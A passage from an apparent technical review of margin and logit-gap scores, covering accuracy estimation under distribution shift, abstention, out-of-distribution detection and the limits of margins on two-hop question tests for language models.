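Later methods replace the assumption behind the single threshold with others. Xie, Odonnat and colleagues (2024), in *MANO*, start from the idea that a good decision boundary runs through regions with few inputs. If many new inputs lie close to a boundary, the boundary is probably in the wrong place for them, and accuracy is probably low. Their method, MaNo, converts each input's logits into $K$ positive numbers $p_{ik}$ that add up to 1, and combines them over all $N$ inputs:

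$$S = \left(\frac{1}{NK}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{k=1}^{K} p_{ik}^4\right)^{1/4}.$$

The fourth power gives most of the weight to confident predictions. With ten classes, the score is 0.56 if every prediction assigns all the probability to one class, and 0.1 if every prediction spreads it evenly across the classes.

The exponential in softmax magnifies errors in large logits. When the predictions across a set are on average not too confident, MaNo therefore replaces $e^z$ with $1 + z + z^2/2$ and then subtracts the smallest result. For logits of 10, 5 and 0, this lowers the top class's share of the total from 0.993 to 0.77. Unlike softmax, the replacement has the flaw of depending on the general level of the logits. Adding 10 to all three logits changes no prediction but lowers the top class's share further, to 0.70. MaNo keeps softmax for sets on which the model is very confident, even if the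 model is wrong.

Xie and colleagues measured how well a straight line fits the relationship between each score and true accuracy across shifted datasets. The table gives $R^2$, averaged over three network architectures. The last three rows use images that differ in style, such as photographs and drawings of the same kinds of object.

| Images | Average confidence | Threshold method | MaNo |
|---|---|---|---|
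| CIFAR-10, corrupted | 0.92 | 0.93 | 0.996 |
| ImageNet, corrupted | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| PACS | 0.44 | 0.49 | 0.89 |
| Office-Home | 0.77 | 0.48 | 0.85 |
| DomainNet | 0.67 | 0.51 | 0.90 |

All three do well on corruptions but differ on changes of style. On PACS, where the model was badly calibrated, the replacement for softmax accounts for much of MaNo's advantage. With one of the three architectures, replacing softmax raised $R^2$ from 0.54 to 0.83. On Office-Home, where calibration was good, the replacement made almost no difference.

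A high $R^2$ does not mean that the score equals the accuracy, since a score that was always half the accuracy would also have an $R^2$ of 1. To turn MaNo scores into percentages, Xie and colleagues fitted a line to labelled, corrupted ImageNet images, then applied it to images with different corruptions. This adds the assumption that the line stays the same across shifts and, unlike the threshold method, requires labelled examples of some shifts.

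In *ALSA*, Liu, Baktashmotlagh and colleagues (2025) object to using one threshold for every class. On a set of bird photographs, they found that errors for one of the two predicted classes extended much further from the decision boundary than errors for the other, so the same confidence was less reliable for the first class.

The ALSA method places learned reference points, called anchors, among the logit vectors of labelled familiar inputs. Each anchor raises or lowers the estimated probability that a nearby prediction is correct, and its influence fades with distance. Predictions far from every anchor count as guesses, with a probability of $1/K$. ALSA averages these probabilities over the new inputs to estimate accuracy. The method works if predictions at a given position in logit space are as likely to be correct after the shift as before it.

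Liu and colleagues argue that raw logits contain information about size that softmax discards, but they measure distance by the angle between logit vectors. This ignores the vectors' length, so logits of 2, 1.5 and −1 are at distance zero from 20, 15 and −10. Any advantage of raw logits must come from something other than length, such as the separate treatment of classes or the general level of the logits, which affects the angle.

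Their comparison reports the average error of each estimate in percentage points:

| New inputs | Average confidence | Threshold method | ALSA |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, corrupted | 6.6 | 2.3 | 4.2 |
| CIFAR-100, corrupted | 9.5 | 3.9 | 6.6 |
| ImageNet, newly collected | 3.6 | 0.8 | 3.2 |
| Amazon reviews, first subgroup | 3.7 | 5.9 | 1.0 |
| Office objects, another image source | 38.7 | 41.6 | 7.8 |
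| Scientific papers from other years | 9.1 | 25.3 | 1.3 |

The threshold method was best on the three image sets most similar to those it became known for, and ALSA was best on the rest. On the reviews and the scientific papers, the threshold method did worse than even average confidence. So the ranking of methods depends on the shift, as one would expect from the impossibility result, and nobody can tell from the unlabelled inputs which ranking applies.

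### Declining to answer

The usual measures for abstention are coverage (the share of inputs the model answers) and risk (the share of those answers that are wrong). Raising the threshold lowers coverage and should also lower risk.

Liang and colleagues use the gap between the two highest logits itself as the score. They tested it on a large image classifier that is about 89% accurate on ImageNet, a classifier of animals in camera-trap photographs, and a classifier of Amazon reviews. The table shows the risk averaged over all coverages up to 10%, where the model answers only the cases it is most confident about, and over all coverages up to 100%.

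| Test inputs | Gap, up to 10% | Softmax, up to 10% | Gap, up to 100% | Softmax, up to 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 0.16% | 3.20% | 2.39% | 3.38% |
| ImageNet with corrupted images | 0.24% | 4.52% | 4.77% | 5.93% |
| ImageNet with unknown classes | 1.04% | 13.1% | 11.7% | 12.6% |
| Camera traps, old and new locations | 1.84% | 1.38% | 10.0% | 10.1% |
| Reviews, old and new users | 1.83% | 1.88% | 14.2% | 14.0% |

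On ImageNet, the gap was far better than the softmax score at identifying the most reliable answers. When the test images included unknown classes, the risk under the softmax score rose again as coverage approached zero, almost to its level at full coverage, so the answers with the highest softmax probabilities were hardly more reliable than the rest. For camera traps and reviews, the choice of score made little difference, and softmax was slightly better in some columns.

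A simulation with four overlapping clusters suggests that rejecting inputs with small gaps works better than rejecting those with low softmax probabilities when shifts are small and random. Rejecting small gaps removes points near the boundaries between classes, where most errors remain after such shifts. Rejecting low softmax probabilities mainly removes points near the centre, where all four classes meet. After large shifts, many points lie deep inside the wrong cluster with a wide gap, and the advantage disappears at high coverage. Liang and colleagues consider this less worrying in practice, because few people would deploy a classifier that performs so badly overall.

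These tests measure how well a score ranks the test inputs, but they don't show where to set the threshold before the labels are known. In the earlier example of 1,000 images, a model that answers only when the score is above the threshold has a risk of 5.6% on familiar images. With the same threshold, the risk on the new images is 14% in the first case and 29% in the second.

The ranking can also fail, most obviously when the model follows a spurious feature and its errors have wide gaps. A cleaner example is the numerical one with two-hop questions about novels and birthplaces, where the top-two gap was 0.5 for the model that gave the right city and 0.9 for the model that gave the writer. A rule that accepts gaps above 0.7 would accept every wrong answer and reject every right one.

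Those questions have single-token answers. When a language model writes freely, the gap at one token may also reflect a choice of wording. If "Paris" and "The" have almost the same logit at the start of an answer, the gap is close to zero even if the model would name Paris either way, so a small gap at that token is a poor reason to abstain.

### Detecting unknown classes

When a model has no logit for an input's correct class, one would expect no clear winner and therefore a small gap between the two highest logits. A hard choice between two known classes can also produce a small gap, so the gap does not always distinguish the two cases. Suppose a five-class model has classes for husky and wolf but not for fox. It gives a husky that looks like a wolf logits of 10, 9, 0, 0 and 0, and gives a fox logits of 3, 2, 2, 2 and 2. The gap is 1 for both.

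Liang, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection*, compare the highest logit with several others. Their score, LogitGap, is

$$\frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{j=2}^{N}\left(z_{(1)} - z_{(j)}\right),$$

where $z_{(j)}$ is the $j$-th highest logit and $N$ is the number of logits in the comparison. With $N = 2$, it is the top-two gap. With $N = 5$, it is 7.75 for the husky and 1 for the fox. Distant rivals make an average gap a poor test of whether an answer is correct, but here they are useful, since the question is whether the input resembles any known class at all.

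LogitGap did best when $N$ was between 20% and 50% of the number of classes, and worse when it was much smaller or larger. This counts against the plain top-two gap for this task. The default version uses 20%, while a second version chooses $N$ using up to 100 familiar images and artificial outliers made by mixing features and adding noise. Both rest on the assumption that unknown classes produce flatter logits than known ones.

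The standard test sets the threshold so that 95% of images from known classes pass, then counts how many images from unknown classes also pass. A lower count is better. The first two rows use CLIP, a model that matches images with descriptions, and the last uses an ordinary image classifier.

| Known classes | Highest softmax probability | Highest logit | LogitGap |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, 1,000 classes | 78.8% | 77.5% | 75.2% |
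| ImageNet, 100 classes | 49.9% | 46.7% | 44.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | 37.2% | 48.2% | 34.9% |

LogitGap has the lowest figure in each row, but the gains are small relative to the remaining error. With all 1,000 ImageNet classes, three quarters of the unknown images are still mistaken for known ones.

Liang, Hou and colleagues also prove that LogitGap is at least as good as the highest softmax probability if one first divides the logits by a temperature $\tau$ above $2(K-1)$. For 1,000 classes, that is a temperature above 1,998, whereas ordinary softmax has a temperature of 1. At very high temperatures, the highest softmax probability is approximately

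$$\frac{1}{K}\left(1 + \frac{z_{(1)} - \bar{z}}{\tau}\right),$$

where $\bar{z}$ is the mean of all the logits. This ranks inputs in the same order as LogitGap with all classes included, so the theorem says little about the softmax scores that people use. The formula does show how the scores are related: as the temperature rises, the softmax ranking moves from that of the top-two gap to that of the average gap.

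*A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier, 2025) makes a broader comparison, testing 20 scores on image classifiers trained on four datasets, and suggests that no single score is best in all cases. It groups the unfamiliar datasets into near, middle and far by their distance from the training images in CLIP's feature space.

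Scores based on softmax probabilities were best at catching a model's mistakes on familiar images. For convolutional networks and datasets close to the training data, the highest logit and energy, a smoothed version of it, were usually among the best scores. On more distant datasets, scores based on the network's last-layer features did best. The best scores for a fine-tuned vision transformer were different, and most of them measured how badly an input's features fit the main patterns in the training features. Changing the training loss also changed some of the best scores.

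Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier call the highest logit and energy "margin-based", but neither score subtracts the score of a rival class. The gap between the top two logits is not among the 20 scores they tested, so their result for near datasets is not evidence for it. Their result also does not contradict Liang and colleagues, who found that the highest logit performed much worse than the gap on ImageNet. Liang and colleagues counted every kind of error, whereas Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier compared unfamiliar images only with familiar ones that the model had classified correctly.

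If the best score depends on the model, one could try to choose it from the model itself. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier trained a selector on one convolutional architecture to predict a shortlist of good scores from the geometry of the last layer, then applied it to another architecture. Compared with always using the best single score, the shortlist reduced the shortfall from the ideal choice by 51% for near datasets, 67% for middle ones and 84% for far ones. These reductions were calculated using the best-performing score in each shortlist. The shortlists contained between four and seven scores on average, and a user without labels would still have to choose among them.

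### Very distant inputs

One might expect a network to become less confident the less an input resembles its training data. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, prove that the opposite happens along almost every straight line out from the origin. Their argument has three steps:

1. A ReLU network divides the space of inputs into a finite number of regions, and within each region every logit is a linear function of the input plus a constant.
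2. Multiply an input $x$ by a growing number $\alpha$. Because there are finitely many regions, $\alpha x$ eventually enters one that it never leaves.
3. From then on, each logit changes at a constant rate. Unless two classes tie for the highest rate, one class pulls ahead of all the others without limit.

If the two leading logits are $0.3\alpha + 1$ and $0.2\alpha + 2$, the gap is 4 at $\alpha = 50$, 9 at $\alpha = 100$ and 99 at $\alpha = 1{,}000$. As $\alpha$ grows, the softmax probability of the winning class approaches 1, whatever the input is. No threshold on the gap can detect such inputs, and a fixed softmax temperature only shifts the effect to larger $\alpha$. The theorem requires that no two classes have logits with identical slopes in any region, which should hold for almost any normally trained network.

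Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend to Extrapolate Predictably*, report the reverse in experiments. They trained networks on eight datasets, seven of images and one of Amazon reviews, and measured how easily a simple model could tell new inputs from the training data. The easier this was, the closer the networks' outputs came to a constant, which was usually near the best prediction a network could make without looking at the input. For a classifier, that prediction is the share of each class in the training data.

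Their explanation is that trained layers respond strongly to a few directions, which familiar inputs share. Unfamiliar inputs match these directions less well, so their signal shrinks from layer to layer. By the end, the output depends mainly on the constants that the network adds at each layer. In small image networks, they found that the signal shrank in the later layers as they rotated the images or added noise. Adversarial inputs were an exception, which makes sense because an adversary looks for changes that the network responds to.

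The two findings are compatible because they concern different kinds of distance. Take a simplified two-class network and write the difference between its logits as

$$r\,(w \cdot u) + b,$$

where $r$ is the length of the input, $u$ its direction, $w$ the direction to which the network responds, and $b$ a constant. Hein and colleagues keep $u$ fixed and let $r$ grow, so the difference grows without limit unless $w \cdot u$ is exactly zero. In the experiments by Kang and colleagues, mainly $u$ changes. As $w \cdot u$ shrinks towards zero, the difference approaches $b$.

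With $b = 0$ and $r = 1$, a familiar input with $w \cdot u = 5$ has a gap of 5, and an unfamiliar one with $w \cdot u = 0.05$ has a gap of 0.05. Making the unfamiliar input 200 times longer raises its gap to 10, twice that of the familiar one. Pixel values have a maximum, which limits how far an image can be scaled. For example, a uniformly mid-grey image can only double in length before it is completely white. Hein and colleagues say that the theorem does not directly apply to images, and the theory in Kang and colleagues covers only inputs of length at most 1. The risk of unlimited confidence is more relevant to unbounded measurements, such as a sensor reading in the wrong unit.

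Drift towards a constant prediction does not always produce a small gap. If the training classes are equally common, the constant prediction gives them equal probabilities and the gap shrinks to zero. But if there are two classes and one contains 90% of the training examples, the constant prediction gives that class a probability of 0.9, and the gap is $\ln 9$, or about 2.2. A threshold below this value would accept an unrecognisable input.

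Changing the training objective can make this drift lead a network to abstain when the inputs shift. Kang and colleagues trained networks to predict the reward for each possible action, with 1 for a correct answer, −4 for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. With ten equally common classes, the best constant prediction is −3.5 for every class and 0 for abstaining, so a network that drifts towards it abstains. On four image datasets, these networks abstained more often as the shift grew and earned more reward than standard classifiers, which almost never abstained. Their reward was fairly close to that of classifiers whose confidence Kang and colleagues had calibrated with labels from the shifted data.

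## What a positive margin on held-out questions does not establish

Suppose a language model has a positive minimum margin $q$ on every one of several hundred held-out two-hop questions about novels and their authors' birthplaces. It is tempting to conclude that the model has learned the rule "find the writer, then find where the writer was born". That conclusion combines five claims:

1. The model's highest-scoring answer matches the label on the tested questions.
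2. It will also match on other questions.
3. The model reaches the answer by the intended route.
4. The labels are true.
5. The model will output the answer in use.

The first claim is true by definition if the margin is positive on each question and covers every token the model could output. An average margin can be positive while many answers are wrong, and a margin computed over a shortlist ignores every token outside it. The other four claims need further evidence.

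### From tested questions to other questions

If a model's true error rate is $p$, it gets $n$ independent questions all right with probability $(1-p)^n$. At 95% confidence, a perfect score rules out every error rate for which this probability is below 5%. The largest remaining error rate is

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n},$$

because $-\ln 0.05$ is about 3. A perfect score on 100 questions leaves room for an error rate of up to 3%, and one on 3,000 questions for up to 0.1%. A single error among the $n$ answers raises the limit to about $4.7/n$.

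Larger margins do not lower this limit, because the calculation uses only their signs. Suppose 100 measured margins have a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 1. If the margins on all questions were normally distributed with that mean and standard deviation, about one in 3.5 million would be negative. But 2% of all questions could have a margin of −5, and a random sample of 100 would miss all of them 13% of the time.

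The questions also have to be independent. If 1,000 questions concern only ten writers, and the model gets either all or none of the questions about a given writer right, the test amounts to ten trials. At 95% confidence, a perfect score then rules out only failure rates above 26% of writers.

Even a large independent sample supports conclusions only about the distribution it came from. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, trained a small transformer on 40,000 invented facts and on 273,600 two-hop questions built from 95% of those facts. The model eventually answered new questions perfectly when both facts came from that 95%. With 3,000 test questions of this kind, the formula gives an upper bound of 0.1% on the error rate. But accuracy stayed near chance when the second fact came from the other 5%, even though the model had learned those facts individually.

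A model can also answer held-out questions about one group of people but fail on the same kind of question about another. Karmim, Martí and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure*, trained GPT-2 models on biographies of 100,000 invented people, each with a friend and an enemy. For one group, the text also contained two-hop statements, such as the birthday of someone's friend. The researchers then fine-tuned the model on questions about three quarters of that group. In the best condition, it correctly answered 76% of two-hop questions about the remaining quarter, but only about 1% for people who had appeared solely in biographies.

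Missing facts cannot explain most of this difference. The model answered 82% of one-hop questions about the second group correctly, so if knowing one fact were independent of knowing the other, it would have known both for about 67% of the two-hop questions. The 76% may partly reflect recall of two-hop statements from pretraining. A test with questions about only the first group would miss the failure, no matter how many questions it had.

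Unrelated text in the prompt can also reduce accuracy. Allen-Zhu (2025), in *Physics of Language Models*, gave models three birth years and three statements such as "Bob was born in the same year as Ann", then asked for Bob's birth year without any written reasoning. Guessing among the three years is right 33% of the time. Base models (pretrained transformers with no further training) with 8 billion parameters reached about 50%, but most of this advantage over guessing disappeared when the prompt also contained 500 unrelated tokens.

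A test supports a claim about a wider population only if it samples that population and gives separate results for each important group. For two-hop questions, the groups should at least distinguish facts that training used as second hops from facts that appeared in training only on their own. A perfect score on 3,000 questions may include only 30 from a rare group, for which the upper limit on the error rate is about 10%. A proof, such as the two-hop theorem for its simple model, can cover every question without sampling, but only under its assumptions.

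### From a correct answer to the intended route

A model can answer a two-hop question about a novel by identifying its writer and then the writer's city, or by associating the novel directly with the city. Both routes can produce the same logits and therefore the same margin, but they can give different answers to more complicated questions.

Lin and colleagues tested this by increasing the number of first-hop relations, always including identity examples in training. For example, a novel might have an author, a translator and an illustrator, each born in a different city. With one relation, models in the style of LLaMA, Qwen3 and Gemma were almost always right on unseen two-hop questions, but their accuracy fell steadily as the number of relations rose to nine. As described earlier, the accuracy of a standard GPT-2 and of the simple additive model also fell.

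Direct association would explain this decline. With one relation, each novel needs a link to only one city. With nine, it needs links to nine cities, and the relation in the question has to select the right one. An additive model cannot always do this. Suppose these are the birthplaces:

| | Author born in | Translator born in |
|---|---|---|
| Novel A | Paris | Rome |
| Novel B | Rome | Paris |

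For each token, let $D$ be its logit for Paris minus its logit for Rome. The model answers a question by adding the $D$ values of the novel, the relation and "birthplace". The total must be positive for A's author and B's translator, and negative for A's translator and B's author. But both pairs of questions have the same combined total,

$$D_A + D_B + D_{\text{author}} + D_{\text{translator}} + 2D_{\text{birthplace}},$$

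which cannot be both positive and negative. At least one of the four questions therefore has a margin of zero or less, however long training continues. A model that first identifies the person does not have this problem.

Lin and colleagues' data do not follow this exact pattern, and the argument does not apply to deep transformers, which do more than add rows. More relations also mean more facts to learn, which could itself lower accuracy. The decline is consistent with direct association but does not prove it.

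More weight decay or smaller starting weights substantially restored accuracy on the harder tasks. To make the starting weights smaller, Lin and colleagues drew them with a standard deviation of $d^{-\gamma}$, where $d$ is the number of inputs to a layer and $\gamma$ is above 0.5. With $d = 768$ and $\gamma = 0.8$, for example, the standard deviation is about 0.005, compared with 0.02 in a standard GPT-2.

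The regularised models also seemed to use the bridge more. Their internal state after processing the novel and the first relation moved closer to their state after processing the writer's name, which did not happen in standard GPT-2. This evidence is suggestive at best because it comes from t-SNE plots, which compress many dimensions into two and can distort distances. In one GPT-2 model with small starting weights, this alignment and test accuracy rose together during training.

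Lin and colleagues also fine-tuned pretrained language models on single facts and then left the first relation out of the questions, as in "the novel was born in the city of". Given these shortened prompts, the models strongly favoured the right city for two-hop questions they answered correctly after fine-tuning, but its probability rose only slightly for questions they still got wrong. Lin and colleagues interpret this as the models linking the subject directly to the answer, and found the same association on MuSiQue, another multi-hop question set.

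However, a model might interpret the odd shortened question as one about the author and still take two steps. Pretrained models' training data may also contain the two facts together, or even the answer. In a separate check, Lin and colleagues found that pretrained OLMo 2 models could reliably repeat the name of a bridge. They suggest that ordinary text already teaches something like the identity examples, which would explain why such models can sometimes combine facts without special training.

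#### Looking for the intermediate answer

Researchers can also look for the bridge inside the model. *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?* (Khandelwal and Pavlick, 2025) used the logit lens, which applies the model's final output step to its earlier layers to see which tokens score highest there. Khandelwal and Pavlick gave Llama 3 models two-step tasks with ten worked examples in each prompt, and examined cases where the model could do both steps separately.

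When the 3-billion-parameter model translated a word's antonym into Spanish, the English antonym usually appeared in the middle layers before the Spanish word. When it correctly gave the birth year of a film's director, the director's name did not appear. In 82% of the examples, the signal for an intermediate answer was either strong or almost absent. This signal was only weakly related to accuracy across tasks ($r^2 = 0.22$), so a high score does not show whether the model used an intermediate answer.

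Finding the bridge does not prove that the model uses it either. Ye, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *How does Transformer Learn Implicit Reasoning?*, trained an eight-layer GPT-2 on invented facts and two-hop questions. Early in training, the model had memorised its training questions but could not answer new ones. The logit lens could already identify the bridge in 92% of the cases where the first fact also appeared in two-hop training questions, but the later layers did not yet use it.

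Longer chains make the order of events less clear. In *Layer-Order Inversion*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) examined two- to four-hop questions that GPT-J and Llama 3 8B answered correctly. They copied internal states from each model into a separate prompt and had the model describe what the states contained. On four-hop questions in Llama 3, the final answer first became readable at the last token at layer 4.2 on average, while the first bridge became readable at the subject's last token at layer 5.6. This reversal is hard to reconcile with a strict sequence of steps, though they did not find it in two-hop questions. They propose that early layers recall many related facts at once and later layers select among them.

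#### Why the second hop fails

Ye and colleagues found that the model learned in three stages. It first memorised the training questions, then combined familiar facts in new ways, and finally answered questions whose first fact had never been part of a two-hop training question. It never learned to do this for the second fact. When they removed particular facts from the second position in training, the model failed on new questions that needed those facts there, even if it had seen them in the first position.

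Zhang and colleagues offer an explanation based on the order in which a transformer's layers process information. When the model learns the single fact "this writer was born in Paris", the lower layers can retrieve "Paris" and the upper layers only have to pass it on. In a two-hop question, the lower layers have to find the writer first, so the upper layers have to retrieve the birthplace. If training never required the upper layers to retrieve that fact, they cannot supply it.

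To support this, Zhang and colleagues tried to predict the model's last layer from its fifth with a linear formula. The prediction was almost perfect for single facts but worse for two-hop questions, which still required computation in the upper layers. They then built a model that passes its internal states through the same layers twice, so facts learned in the first pass are also available in the second. On invented data, a GPT-style version answered 97% of questions correctly when only the second fact was new to two-hop questions, and 84% when both were. On questions built from real Wikidata facts, the figures were 79% and 66%.

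Venuto and Venuto (2026), in *Implicit Reasoning in Transformers*, achieved a similar result by changing only the training data. They added a copy of each fact with a meaningless placeholder in front, which moved the fact to the position of a second hop. A standard GPT-2-like model learned to answer all the held-out two-hop questions in a dataset with 200 entities and 20 relations. The training data had to include both the placeholder copies of familiar facts and ordinary two-hop questions. On a larger dataset, the model improved but did not reach full accuracy in the time available.

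They also tried an adapted version of the identity examples without two-hop training questions, and accuracy stayed at zero. This does not contradict Lin and colleagues' results, because theirs came from a single second-hop relation, whereas here any of the 20 relations could appear in either hop. Together, the studies suggest that the route depends on the training data. A direct association can be enough for a simple task without two-hop training examples, while models trained on many such examples can learn to use the bridge.

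An intervention by Ye and colleagues gives the best evidence about the route a model takes to its answer. Suppose one question asks for the birthplace of novel A's author, and another asks which university novel B's translator attended. They would copy the internal state that seems to represent A's author from the first question into the second. If the model then names the university that A's author attended, which requires the margin for that answer to become positive, the copied state works as an intermediate step. Such transfers worked best in the middle layers at the position of the first relation, and almost never worked while the model was still memorising.

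Training the model further to give a different birthplace for the writer would be a less reliable test, because the same update could also change a direct association between the novel and the city.

### From the label to the truth

Because the margin depends on the label, a wrong label can give a wrong answer a positive margin. If 2% of a test's labels are wrong and the margin is positive on every question, the model has answered 2% of the questions incorrectly.

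Huang and colleagues also ran their test of withheld implications on five pretrained language models, to see how readily the models learn false or arbitrary rules. For each of five topics, they divided 100 invented people equally among five pairs of a fact and an implication, such as Paris and French. They fine-tuned the models on every person's fact but on the implication for only four people per pair, then tested the models on the implication for the other 80 people.

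Only the ordinary city–language pairs reflected a real connection. In a second version, Huang and colleagues reassigned the languages so that every pair was wrong, such as Paris with Mandarin. The other three topics paired countries with programming languages, professions with disliked colours, and sports with music, which have no causal connection.

The table shows the average rank of the labelled answer among ten candidates, which were the five possible answers of each kind. Rank 0 is the best.

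| Model | City–language | City–wrong language | Country–programming language | Profession–colour | Sport–music |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.00 | 0.19 | 0.19 | 1.64 | 0.56 |
| OLMo-7B | 0.07 | 1.33 | 0.15 | 1.84 | 0.17 |
| Qwen-2-7B | 0.13 | 4.55 | 3.63 | 0.82 | 0.40 |
| Mistral-7B-v0.3 | 0.00 | 2.10 | 1.48 | 1.15 | 1.28 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.00 | 1.18 | 0.77 | 0.93 | 0.63 |

Random ordering would give an average rank of 4.5. A model that had learned only which kind of answer to give, such as a programming language, would average 2. Of the 20 results for false or arbitrary pairs, 17 are below 2 and 10 are below 1, so the models often extended the pairing to new people. Qwen did not extend it for wrong languages or programming languages, and some other results are too close to 2 to show much.

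A low average rank also limits how many margins can be negative. The top candidate has rank 0 and every other candidate has a rank of at least 1. Gemma's average of 0.19 therefore means that the labelled answer had a positive margin, among these ten candidates, on at least 81% of the questions about programming languages. Tokens outside the ten could still have had higher logits. With an average of 1.64, every margin could be negative.

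The results may somewhat overstate the models' performance. Huang and colleagues tried six learning rates for each model and topic, and reported the one with the best test rank. They also suggest that the real city–language pairs were easier to learn because they matched what the models had already learned.

In a further test with 500 real people, ten birthplaces were randomly matched with ten sports, and the models were trained on the sport for half the people. Average ranks ranged from 0.68 for Gemma to 3.30 for Qwen. If the candidates again included all ten birthplaces and all ten sports, ranking the sports first but in random order would give an average of 4.5. The models extended an arbitrary pattern even to people who may have appeared in their earlier training data, although Llama's result varied greatly between runs.

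If a model infers that a person codes in Python only from their country of birth, that inference is a hallucination, even if the margin is positive and the test counts it as correct. The rule that links cities to languages also has exceptions, since some people who live in Paris do not speak French. To check whether the labels are true, testers need a source other than the rule that generated the data, such as a record of the languages each person speaks. Arbitrary pairs are also a useful control. If a model extends them as readily as real pairs, its success on the real pairs does not show that it can tell a justified inference from a coincidence.

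### From the margin to the output

A positive margin guarantees the correct token only under greedy decoding, in which the model always outputs the token with the highest logit. Khandelwal and Pavlick, Zhang and colleagues, and Karmim and colleagues all tested their models this way, but many systems sample tokens instead.

If the correct token's logit is 1 higher than the second-highest logit and all the others are far lower, the correct token has a probability of 0.73. Ten independent samples are then all correct only about 4% of the time. Dividing the logits by a temperature of 0.5 before sampling raises the probability to 0.88, while a temperature of 2 lowers it to 0.62.

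Answers with several tokens need a positive margin at every step. Let $q_t$ be the margin of the $t$-th token of the answer, given the question and all the correct tokens before it. With greedy decoding, the model outputs the complete answer if

$$\min_t q_t > 0,$$

where the last step is the token that ends the answer. A single negative margin changes the output, and the later margins then refer to a text that the model will not produce. When sampling, the probabilities multiply, so five tokens with a probability of 0.73 each give the complete answer only 21% of the time. The sharp drop in accuracy for longer names in the experiment on reversed facts shows how much length can matter.

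A correct answer can have a positive margin at every step and still not be the most probable answer. Suppose the correct answer is "New York", and the model gives "New" a probability of 0.6 and "Los" 0.4. After "New", it gives "York" 0.35, "Orleans" 0.33 and "Haven" 0.32, while "Angeles" always follows "Los". Both margins for "New York" are positive, so greedy decoding produces it. But its total probability is 0.21, compared with 0.40 for "Los Angeles". Sampling would therefore produce "Los Angeles" more often than "New York", and a search for the most probable complete answer would always choose "Los Angeles".

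Wording affects the margin as well as the top-two gap. If the label is "Paris" and the model starts a correct answer with "The city is", the margin at the first token is negative. Testers can add up the probabilities of all acceptable wordings, or let the model write freely and judge the meaning of its answer.

The sign of a model's margin is a weaker guide to whether its final answer is correct when the model writes out its reasoning first. Khandelwal and Pavlick measured how often models failed a two-step task despite being able to do both steps separately. Across four tasks, the rate was 49% for GPT-4o and 18% for o4-mini, which could use up to 2,000 tokens of reasoning. A model may therefore have a negative margin when it has to answer immediately and still reach the right answer after reasoning. It may also start with a positive margin and reason its way to a wrong answer. The reasoning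 usually has no single correct next token, so $q$ is not defined for most of it.

The most direct check is to run the complete system with the prompt, temperature and reasoning budget it will have in use, and score its whole answers. If the system samples its output, each question needs several attempts, because one correct answer does not show how often the system would answer that question correctly. Repeated attempts at the same question do not count as independent questions in the $3/n$ formula.
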